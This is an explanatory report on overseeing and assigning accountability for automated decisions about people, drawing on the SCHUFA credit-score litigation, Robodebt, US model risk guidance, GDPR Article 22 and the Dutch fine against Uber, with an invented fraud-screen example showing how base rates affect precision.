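# Oversight of AI decisions that affect people: who answers for them and which controls catch failures

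## Automated decisions and the people who make, check and receive them

An automated decision is an outcome for a particular person that a computer system produces or largely determines. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to pick whom to interview, public bodies to assess benefit claims, and online platforms to suspend accounts. Many of these are significant decisions, meaning they have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as the loss of income, credit, work or care. Overseeing them means supervising the systems, finding and correcting decisions that went wrong, and settling beforehand who must do each task.

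### A loan refusal in Germany

In July 2018 a German consumer applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a service of TeamBank. Before answering, TeamBank obtained her credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, as it does for every application. PPC Land describes the case in *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

SCHUFA keeps 943 million records on 67.9 million people and 6 million businesses. To score an applicant, it groups her with people who have similar characteristics and uses their past payments to estimate how likely she is to pay. One applicant scored 85.96% on a special scorecard that SCHUFA used for EasyCredit. The scorecard drew on TeamBank's own record of defaults and produced harsher ratings than SCHUFA's standard model for banks.

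The threshold came next. This is the score at which a person's treatment changes. SCHUFA's score estimates the chance that a person will pay, so a lender refuses people who score below the threshold. In fraud detection, by contrast, a high score usually means strong suspicion, and the system flags everyone above the threshold. PPC Land gives no numerical cut-off, but a score of 85.96% was labelled "significantly increased to high risk", and TeamBank refused the loan. SCHUFA had no negative payment entry for the applicant, and she had met her mortgage commitments.

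If the score was accurate, about 86 of every 100 applicants with her score would have repaid, but a bank that refuses applicants at that score turns away all 100. The bank may have had good commercial reasons, since 14 defaults can easily cost more than the other 86 loans earn in interest. But it could not tell from the score whether this woman would have been one of the 86 who repaid.

### Who is involved

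Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, borrow two terms from the EU's AI Act that are also useful outside it. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. SCHUFA was the provider here and TeamBank the deployer, though the distinction is slightly less clear because the scorecard included the bank's default data. Sources also disagree about whose risk label it was. PPC Land attributes it to TeamBank, whereas IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, attributes it to SCHUFA. An applicant who wants to contest the label needs to know which organisation to write to.

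The decision owner is the named person within the deployer who answers for the outcomes of one kind of decision, such as the head of consumer lending for loan refusals. A reviewer checks individual outputs and can change them. The affected person is whoever has to live with the outcome, and may never have dealt with the provider.

Decision-support systems only give a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. In Baum and Laux's example, a judge sees a risk score for reoffending but still has to decide on parole, weighing the score against the facts of the case and the judge's own legal reasoning. TeamBank described its practice similarly, saying the score was one of several factors, along with income and existing debts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which arose from this loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be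 an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The administrative court in Wiesbaden later found that TeamBank had relied on the score heavily enough to meet that test.

A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved before it takes effect. A clerk who signs every refusal without reading it is not meaningfully involved, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a decision was not solely automated.

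### Watching a system and answering for it

Human oversight means people supervising a system, judging its outputs and intervening where needed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that it has to be deliberate, so an organisation must assign people to the task, train them and give them a place in its structure. A colleague who happens to notice an odd refusal does not count. Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

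Being accountable for a decision, by contrast, means having to explain it, accept someone else's judgement of it, and put things right if it was wrong. The SCHUFA case is almost entirely about accountability. The applicant asked for an explanation of her score in August 2018 and got standard text about the kinds of data that go into scores. In October she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act in June 2020. She went to court the next month. The court referred questions to the CJEU in October 2021, received the answer in December 2023, and ruled in late 2025 that the commissioner must make SCHUFA explain the score by reference to her own data. More than seven years after her request, she had won a better explanation, but the loan was no longer at issue.

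An organisation can monitor its automated decisions carefully without giving refused customers reasons or a remedy, and a right to reasons does not prevent the next wrong refusal. Gaube and colleagues warn most strongly against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm but give them no power to do so, because these create an illusion of control. Reviewers are in that position if they are not allowed to overturn a refusal, or if their quota leaves them no time to read the file.

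### The arithmetic of a fraud screen

How many errors there are for an overseer to catch depends on a few numbers that are easy to misread. In an invented example, a company runs a screen that checks 100,000 accounts every month and suspends those it suspects of fraud. The base rate, meaning the share of all screened accounts that are fraudulent, is 1%. The screen catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

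| Invented fraud screen, one month | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest accounts | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All accounts | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 honest customers whom the screen flags are false positives, and the 100 fraudulent accounts it lets through are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged, here 900 out of 5,850, or 15.4%, so eleven of every thirteen customers who lose their accounts are honest.

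Nothing in this screen is broken. It handles 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 95% of the honest ones correctly, which sounds respectable. The trouble lies in the base rate: there are 99 honest accounts for every fraudulent one, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a small one. In general, with a base rate *b*, a share *s* of the guilty caught and a share *f* of the innocent wrongly flagged,

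precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

If 10% of the accounts were fraudulent, the same hypothetical screen would correctly flag 9,000 people and wrongly flag 4,500, and its precision would rise to 66.7%. If 0.1% were fraudulent, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, and its precision would be 1.8%. A deployer that buys a system because of its precision elsewhere should therefore ask how common fraud was there.

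Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The hypothetical screen classifies 94,950 of 100,000 accounts correctly, just under 95%, while a screen that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly.

The company can raise the threshold, which spares some honest customers but lets more fraud through. False positives harm customers who have done nothing wrong, while the company or the fraudster's victims pay for false negatives. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these harms, because mathematics alone can't determine where to set the threshold.

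### Where the overseer stands

An organisation can ask its overseers to approve each decision, to watch and intervene in exceptions, or to review totals. The customary names for these positions, used in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop". The plain descriptions are safer than these names. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that putting a human in, on or next to a loop tells the reader little about what the person controls, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows EU guidelines of 2019, uses another term, "human-in-command", for the person with ultimate authority.

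**Approving each decision.** Baum and Laux compare the person who approves each decision to a gate, because nothing happens until he or she acts. In the invented fraud screen, every account stays open until a reviewer confirms the flag. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 5,850 flags a month need 975 hours, or six or seven full-time staff, and real fraudsters carry on while their cases wait. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this the strongest and slowest form of control and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, reports the same warning from across the literature and adds a second cause, output so fluent that it invites agreement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it, also makes rubber-stamping more likely.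 *LAAF* notes that most independent evaluations of oversight took place under simulated conditions, so it is uncertain how quickly review deteriorates in a working office.

Even a perfect approver has a blind spot. The 100 fraudulent accounts that the screen missed never reach the reviewer's desk.

**Watching and intervening in exceptions.** Here, suspensions go ahead by default, and the overseer can stop or reverse them. Baum and Laux place this change from approval to veto between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If the overseer doesn't respond, the suspension goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

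This takes far fewer staff, but honest customers are harmed if the overseer does not know where to look. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the overseer needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. In the invented screen, a sudden doubling of flags is unusual but may reflect a real wave of fraud. The 4,950 wrong suspensions in an ordinary month are routine, so an alarm that detects only unusual activity would miss them. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

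Baum and Laux would keep the word "oversight" for people in this kind of corrective role. They argue that someone who has to act before the process can run is part of the process and lacks the distance to judge it. Gaube and colleagues think one person can do a task and oversee it at once. For example, a radiologist can use a diagnostic system, correct its report on one patient and tell others about the pattern of errors. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to hold both roles, but they treat this as a design problem and recommend an independent overseer at another level. Their caution seems right for high-volume work, where the approver has the least time to judge the process.

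**Reviewing totals.** Periodic review of aggregate figures costs the least per decision, and it can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as a higher rate of flags in one group of customers than in another. It can also reveal drift, where the incoming data or what they predict changes over time and makes a once adequate model worse. But it misses errors in individual cases, or finds them late. Baum and Laux note that a review after the event changes only future decisions; the suspended customer has already lost the account. A delayed review can still protect individual customers if the company holds a day's suspensions until somebody has looked at the batch, because that person can stop any of them before it takes effect.

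Totals also mislead when nobody has checked the cases they count. A monthly count of 5,850 flags looks the same whether 900 or 90 of them are correct. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running machine-learning systems, describes a related split in which technical teams may judge a system by statistics over the whole population, while business staff look at whether individual outcomes cross a decision threshold. The two groups could disagree in good faith about whether the invented fraud screen works.

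Most deployers will need a mixture of these positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests layering them according to the stakes, with a person approving individual decisions only above a certain value or when they affect vulnerable people. The company in the invented example might let the screen freeze a dormant account at once but require a reviewer's consent before it freezes an account that receives somebody's wages. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* also favours selective human oversight, but it lists as open questions what should trigger a review, which cases should come first and who should settle disagreements.

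### Customers, employees and citizens

The people affected by automated decisions differ in what they can do about a bad one. Customers can in principle go to another company, but this does not help much if that company consults the same credit bureau. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports on a man whose SCHUFA score kept him from new rental and insurance contracts before a court in Bremen awarded him €1,000 in damages. Where a score is decisive for a contract, customers in the EU also have the right to human review, to state their view and to contest the decision, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations.

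Leaving a company is harder for employees and others who depend on it for work, because they lose the income. Objecting is awkward too, since the complaint goes to the organisation that pays them. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, drivers whose accounts Uber's system deactivated on suspicion of fraud lost their Uber income while the block lasted, and Uber has appealed the fine.

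Citizens mostly cannot take their case to a different decision-maker. A prisoner seeking parole cannot choose another court with a different risk score, and someone claiming a benefit has no other office to try. They depend on appeals and the courts, which take time and often cost money. A bank that turns away good borrowers loses their business and may eventually notice, but a benefits office that refuses valid claims saves money unless the claimants appeal.

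## How overseeing AI decisions differs from overseeing ordinary IT

Most organisations already have staff who oversee their computer systems, usually in six ways. Access rights limit who can see or alter data, so that a call-centre worker cannot raise a customer's credit limit. Under change control, someone other than the programmer approves and logs each change to the software. Testers compare the software with its specification, the written account of what it should do. Operations staff track availability, the share of time the system is running. Security staff look for weaknesses and intruders, and backups let the organisation restore its data after a failure.

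Automated decision systems need ordinary IT controls as much as payroll systems do. If a dishonest employee can lower the threshold of a fraud screen, or customers' appeals are lost because a backup failed, people will suffer however good the model is.

Suppose an IT auditor visits the company in the invented fraud-screen example and finds everything in order. Only approved staff can change the threshold, a manager has signed off every software release, the screen ran all month without an outage, and the backups work. The auditor's findings don't mention the 4,950 honest customers who lost their accounts that month, because the audit covered the company's control of the screen and nobody checked whether the screen's decisions about people were correct.

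### Robodebt

The Australian government used a scheme popularly called Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Robodebt used a simple rule, not AI, but it is the most useful case here because the calculation ran as its designers intended and still produced false debts on a huge scale.

Federal Court judge Beach (2026) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* how the Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. If the explanation was missing or insufficient, the department declared a debt, which it could collect from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

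But entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The tax office correctly records her income for the year as 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights without work, but the averaging makes it look as if she hid A$13,000.

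The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a rule invented for this example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. She is entitled to the full A$600 when she earns nothing, but earnings of A$1,000 would reduce that to 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200. The department would therefore demand A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 that she does not owe.

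The same calculation is right for somebody who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so a tester who tried it only on people with steady jobs would have passed it. But welfare recipients often don't have steady jobs. Whiteford, who studied the scheme for the later royal commission, adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

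Officials had evidence of the fault before launch. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand. That figure does not measure how large the differences were, but it was reason enough to pause and investigate. Government lawyers had also advised in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to ministers did not explicitly mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

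The scheme also had ordinary IT problems. Its online service failed so badly that the department had to take on large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. Repairing the website would not have made the debts any more accurate. In 2017 the responsible minister had staff carry out a manual step before the averaging calculation, but this did not cure the fault because the scheme still used averaging.

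External checks also failed to stop the scheme. In March 2017 a tribunal concluded that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt, but the government neither appealed nor stopped using it. The commission also found that two departments had misled the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government. Better testing alone would probably not have protected the people affected, since officials had a damning test result and went ahead. Someone also needed the power and the willingness to stop the scheme.

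Automation did make the harm much larger. The Attorney-General's Department notes that officials had previously averaged incomes fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other information to support the result. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Beach puts the false claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

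The Australian government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Under the settlement, the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's timeline. The A$112 million included legal costs, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

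The royal commission reported in July 2023 and made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. The documents supported a new and more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administering the payments. Beach approved this settlement on 23 June 2026.

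Eligible people from whom the government collected money on a false debt can now take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand for repayment harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a notice from the benefit agency Services Australia, gives October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended, for the first individually assessed ones.

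The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that departments using automated decisions offer a clear path to review, explain in plain language how the process works, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a public body to monitor and audit the technical aspects and fairness of such systems. An organisation could handle ordinary IT controls such as access rights and backups well without doing any of this.

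### What changes when a model learns its rule

Robodebt's rule can be stated in one sentence, and anyone with a calculator can check it. A model trained on thousands of past cases is harder to check, and it behaves differently from ordinary software in some respects. The table pairs each difference with the control an organisation needs to add.

| Ordinary IT control | What it misses when a model decides about people | Added control |
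|---|---|---|
| Testing against a specification | Nobody can write down the right decision for every person | Tests on past cases with known outcomes |
| Finding and fixing defects | Some decisions are wrong although nothing is broken | Limits for each kind of error, and a way for people to get wrong decisions corrected |
| Approving and logging code changes | New data, a supplier's update or a new use can change outcomes although the deployer changed no code | Monitoring, and renewed approval when conditions change |
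| Logging who did what, and when | The log does not show why a person got this outcome | A record of the inputs, the model version and the main factors behind each decision |
| Protecting data from loss and tampering | Intact data may contain the system's own earlier mistakes | Independent investigation of a random sample of cases |

A payroll tester can calculate the correct net pay from the salary and the tax rules, but no such calculation exists for fraud. If the company could write down exactly what fraud looks like, it could program that rule and would not need to train a model on examples. Testers can still check parts of the fraud screen against a specification, such as whether every account receives a score and whether the same data always produce the same score. To find out whether the suspensions are right, they have to compare them with what investigators later established. Even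 a full specification can be wrong, as it was in Robodebt, so somebody must also check it against the law and the facts.

Errors in AI decisions also can't always be fixed like ordinary software bugs. When a payroll system underpays an employee, the IT department looks for the bug and expects the error to disappear once it is fixed. The invented screen, by contrast, suspends honest customers because some of them behave much as fraudsters do, for example by logging in from abroad or suddenly receiving a large payment. A better model may reduce the 4,950 wrong suspensions, but it cannot eliminate them if the available data don't distinguish honest customers from fraudsters. The company therefore has to decide beforehand how many wrong suspensions it will tolerate, and give each suspended customer a way to regain access.

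Drift can also make the screen worse without any entry in the change log. Suppose fraudsters find an easier target and the base rate in the invented example halves, from 1% to 0.5%. The screen now correctly flags 450 accounts and wrongly flags 4,975, so its precision falls from 15.4% to 8.3%, although the code and the threshold have not changed.

The reasons for an AI decision are harder to recover because a log might show only that an account scored 0.93 at 3.12 a.m. and that the system suspended it. If thousands of weighted combinations produced the score, the customer could not tell from a printout of them what to dispute. The company can estimate which inputs moved the score most, but these estimates can mislead. Or it can choose a simpler model, such as a short table of points, and accept some loss of accuracy. Reasons can also be hard to recover because people withhold them. Robodebt's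 rule was easy to explain, but officials kept it out of the papers for ministers.

The last gap in the table is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the company records every suspended customer who does not complain within a month as a confirmed fraudster. None of the 900 fraudsters complain, and neither do 60% of the honest customers, who give up or never see the message. The company then records 3,870 confirmed frauds among 5,850 flags, a precision of 66%, when the true figure is 15.4%. If it trains the next version of the screen on these records, more than three quarters of the customers labelled as fraudsters will be honest.

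In Robodebt, the department treated a missing explanation as proof of a debt, which is the first half of this mechanism. Lenders have a different version of the problem because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. In the fraud example, investigating 200 randomly chosen flags, whether or not the customer had complained, would find about 31 real frauds and show that the 66% figure is misleading. Investigating a sample of unflagged accounts would show what the screen misses.

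### When an approval no longer covers the system

IT departments usually reopen an approval when somebody changes the software. Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that this is too narrow, because a system's practical role can change while its approval and paperwork stay the same. Staff may start to defer to a tool that was meant only to support them, until its recommendation is in effect the decision. A department may start using a model that summarises documents to rank or screen them. Or a provider's routine update may alter the results, and nobody at the deployer thinks to review the system again.

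Her remedy is to ask periodically, and after every material update, change of provider or new connection to other tools, whether the system still shapes the same decision with the same risk. She gives no data on how often approvals become outdated, but her argument is sound because a test result holds only for the conditions of the test.

A deployer can put this into practice by writing the conditions into the approval. For the invented fraud screen, these might be the supplier's version number, the data sources, a rule that the score is used only for suspensions, and a 48-hour deadline for a reviewer to check each suspended account. If any of them changes, the approval lapses until the decision owner renews it. It would lapse, for example, if the lending department began refusing overdrafts to customers with high fraud scores. The code would be the same, but customers would be losing credit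 because of a score that nobody had tested as a predictor of unpaid overdrafts.

Repeating the full review after every model update could be expensive, and a supplier that updates monthly could keep the company constantly re-approving the model. The company can instead keep a fixed set of cases with known answers, run each new version on them, and reopen the full review only if the results move beyond agreed limits or the use changes. For this it needs notice of updates, which the contract should require. If the supplier refuses, the company can run the same cases every week to check whether the answers have changed.

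### Whether existing governance is enough

Banks provide the best support for the objection that AI is only software and that organisations already know how to govern software. They have used statistical models for decades. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, set out how to control these models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7).

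SR 11-7 centres on independent validation, in which people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result, examine whether it works. They review its design, assumptions and data, check how it runs in practice, and compare its forecasts with what happened, including in periods that the developers did not use to build it. Developers may do some of this work, but an independent party must examine it critically. The validators need technical skill and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should either stop using the model or use it only under tight constraints until the deficiencies are fixed.

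Under SR 11-7, banks were also expected to review each model at least once a year after approving it, and to validate material changes. They were expected to study overrides, the cases in which staff set aside the model's output, because a high override rate often means the model needs revision. The same expectations applied to models bought from suppliers. Control over code changes, which is central to IT oversight, was only one of the many controls in SR 11-7.

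Much of the objection is therefore right. Most of the added controls in the table have a counterpart in guidance from 2011, and a bank that follows it well has little new to learn about testing. But these are controls on models, and they go well beyond ordinary IT governance. An employer or benefits office that has only ordinary IT governance cannot rely on the banks' example. The guidance also does not prove that validation works, because it describes good practice without measuring how many faulty models validators stop.

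Model validation also has a different purpose, because the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted to protect banks from losses, bad decisions and damage to their reputation. A validator would pass a credit score like SCHUFA's if its forecasts were accurate, even if the bank refused many good borrowers because of it. Those borrowers would need notice and an appeal, which validation does not provide. The regulators also warned that users are less likely to challenge a model whose results favour them. The Australian government expected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained Robodebt, which gave it a financial reason not to question the debts.

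On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring and the need for independent challenge, but it is looser. It sets no fixed yearly review, and validation is judged by the rigour of the work rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

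The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators consider both too new and fast-changing to include, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these two kinds. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The argument that existing governance already covers AI is therefore weaker for generative and agentic AI than for a conventional credit score.

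The new guidance, SR 26-2, also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Robodebt's division of a year's income by 26 would therefore probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, though it arguably fits the definition in SR 11-7, which covered mathematical techniques and assumptions that turn data into estimates. Neither text ever applied to an Australian department, but the example shows that an organisation that reserves its strictest checks for technically complex systems could miss a failure like Robodebt.

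Overseeing AI decisions differs from overseeing ordinary IT mostly in degree. Conventional software also has gaps in its specifications, cloud suppliers update it overnight, and old code can be so tangled that nobody can explain a result. A fixed ten-factor scorecard may be easier to oversee than a large payroll system. It matters more whether a system works from established facts or from estimates about a person. If a program calculates interest from an agreed rate and a known balance, anyone can check the answer. If it estimates what somebody earned, did or will do, it can be wrong about that person even when the code is correct and every figure in the database is accurate. The Australian government moved from facts to estimates when it set aside the earnings people had reported and used a figure it had calculated by simple division as the record.

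## Listing the decisions and sorting them by their effect on people

An organisation that wants to find all its automated decisions should first list its decisions about people, then look for the software behind them. A list of AI systems would not have included Robodebt, because its calculation was simple division.

### Starting from what happens to people

IT departments usually start from their software register, which lists each product but has little about how it affects people. The register won't show the spreadsheet in which a recruiter gives applicants points and hides every row below 60. It may list an identity-checking service but omit the risk score returned with each check. After a supplier's update adds a button that sorts applicants by "best match", the register still has the old description of the recruitment software. It also won't show that staff paste CVs into a general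 chatbot and ask for the best five.

To build the list from decisions, the organisation follows each group of people it deals with from first contact to last. A customer opens an account, gets a price and a credit limit, and may later have the account suspended, complain, fall into debt or leave. An employee goes through shortlisting, shifts, pay, appraisal and perhaps dismissal. A benefit claimant goes through decisions on eligibility, the amount, inspections and the recovery of overpayments. At each point, whoever compiles the list asks the staff who do the work what outcomes a person can get and what the staff see on screen before they choose. These questions work better than asking whether staff use AI, because a clerk who sees a red or green light next to a name may not think of it as AI.

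The compiler then checks these answers against records. Letter and message templates are useful because each one used to give people bad news belongs to a decision. Invoices and data feeds show which outside companies receive personal data and send back scores. Counts can reveal decisions missing from the list. In the invented example, suppose the account database shows 6,400 suspensions in a month, and the fraud screen explains 5,850 of them. The other 550 need an explanation. Perhaps a payment company's risk score triggered 400 and the collections team suspended 150 accounts from a spreadsheet of late payers, neither of which a search for AI systems would have found.

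Counting finds only decisions that leave a record. Suspending an account leaves one, but ranking an applicant on page nine of the results, where no recruiter looked, may not. To find decisions like these, the compiler has to sit with the staff and watch how they work.

### What an entry records

Each entry should describe one outcome for one group of people. If the company uses its fraud score both to suspend accounts and to refuse overdrafts, it needs two entries, because the decisions harm people differently and may have different owners. The invented fraud screen's entry for suspensions might look like this.

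| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Suspend a customer's account on suspicion of fraud |
| People affected | Account holders: 100,000 screened and 5,850 suspended each month |
| System and provider | Bought fraud model, with its version number and a contact at the supplier |
| Data used | Login locations, devices, payments in and out |
| Output and threshold | Score from 0 to 1; suspension at 0.90 or above |
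| If nobody acts | The account stays suspended |
| Human part | A reviewer checks within 48 hours after the suspension and can reverse it |
| Effect on the person | No access to money, including wages, until the reviewer reverses the suspension |
| Decision owner | Head of payments fraud, by name |
| Sorting result, with the reason | Significant and solely automated, because the suspension comes before the review |
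| Laws that apply | Each law, with the date on which somebody last checked it |
| Reopen the entry if | The model version, data, use or review deadline changes |

Product descriptions tend to leave out what happens if no reviewer acts, so the person compiling the list usually has to ask. The answer shows whether a reviewer's failure to act protects the customer or harms her. The compiler also needs to record why each decision was sorted as it was, so that the next person in the job can tell whether a change in the review process should alter the result.

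A large organisation may find hundreds of decisions. It can fill in every field for the significant ones and give the rest a line each until it has time to add more.

### Three sorting questions

The first question is whether there is a decision about a particular person. If a call centre cuts a named employee's hours because a forecast predicts 9,000 calls on Monday, the roster is a decision about that employee, but the forecast isn't, even if a model calculated it from customers' records. Inaction also counts, because an applicant whom nobody calls has still received an outcome.

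The second question is whether the effect is significant. The compiler should ask what the person would lose, for how long, and how easily the organisation could give it back. The answer should be based on the people with the most to lose. A two-day account suspension is a nuisance to a customer with a second bank account, but may cause a customer without one to miss a rent payment. If the company can't tell these customers apart before suspending them, it should treat the decision as significant for everyone.

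The third question is whether a person takes part before the decision takes effect, with the time, information and authority to change it. In the invented entry nobody does, because the computer decides alone and a reviewer looks at every case only afterwards. Some customers will get their accounts back within 48 hours, which reduces the harm but doesn't change the answer to this question.

A team that runs a system has a reason to answer the last two questions generously, because a lighter classification means less work, so somebody outside the team should check the answers. An entry should stay in the inventory even if the answer to the third question is "yes", because several laws cover decisions that a person formally makes.

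### Article 22 and the credit score

The three questions follow the structure of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The article is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so the person need not object first.

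Article 22 can apply to simple technology as well as advanced systems. The recruiter's spreadsheet is automated processing, and if nobody reads the hidden rows, the applicants in them have received solely automated refusals.

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the CJEU decided on 7 December 2023, depended on the first sorting question. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. If that was right, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The bank could add that an employee had taken part, which would put its refusal outside Article 22 too.

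The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A credit bureau whose scores are used this way needs one of the three exceptions for its scoring, and the CJEU left the German court to examine whether German law provided one.

The judges set no percentage that counts as drawing strongly on a score. A lender could look at its last 1,000 applicants below the threshold and count how many got a loan anyway. If it refused 990, the score probably determines the outcome. That isn't conclusive, because applicants with poor scores may also have low incomes and large debts, and a careful loan officer would refuse most of them without seeing a score. The lender can learn more from applicants whose files were good apart from the score. If it refused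 nearly all of them too, its loan officers are adding very little to the decision.

The ruling also matters outside banking. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. A solar company listing its automated decisions might well overlook the decision about whether a customer gets a visit.

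### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions about people depended on the second and third questions. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and confirmed it publicly four days later. It was the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report.

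The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The organisation added to its complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place from 2018 to 2022.

According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, Uber temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if its system flagged possible fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Sterling's examples of suspected fraud are taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The AP found that Uber had made both kinds of deactivation fully automatically. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it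 made them.

The AP relied on what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) calls the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. According to CNIL's summary, the decisions were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money from them. That is true even of a temporary block, so the AP did not need to find that anyone had permanently lost an account.

Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to contest suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding about drivers with low ratings. The two sides may disagree less than it seems about the temporary blocks. A later review or a successful complaint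 can shorten a block, but the driver has already lost the income for that time, and a short block is still a solely automated decision if nobody looked at the case first.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. That figure covers one reason in one of the five years and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has published no count of its own, so the total remains unknown. An inventory with monthly numbers for each kind of deactivation would have provided the total.

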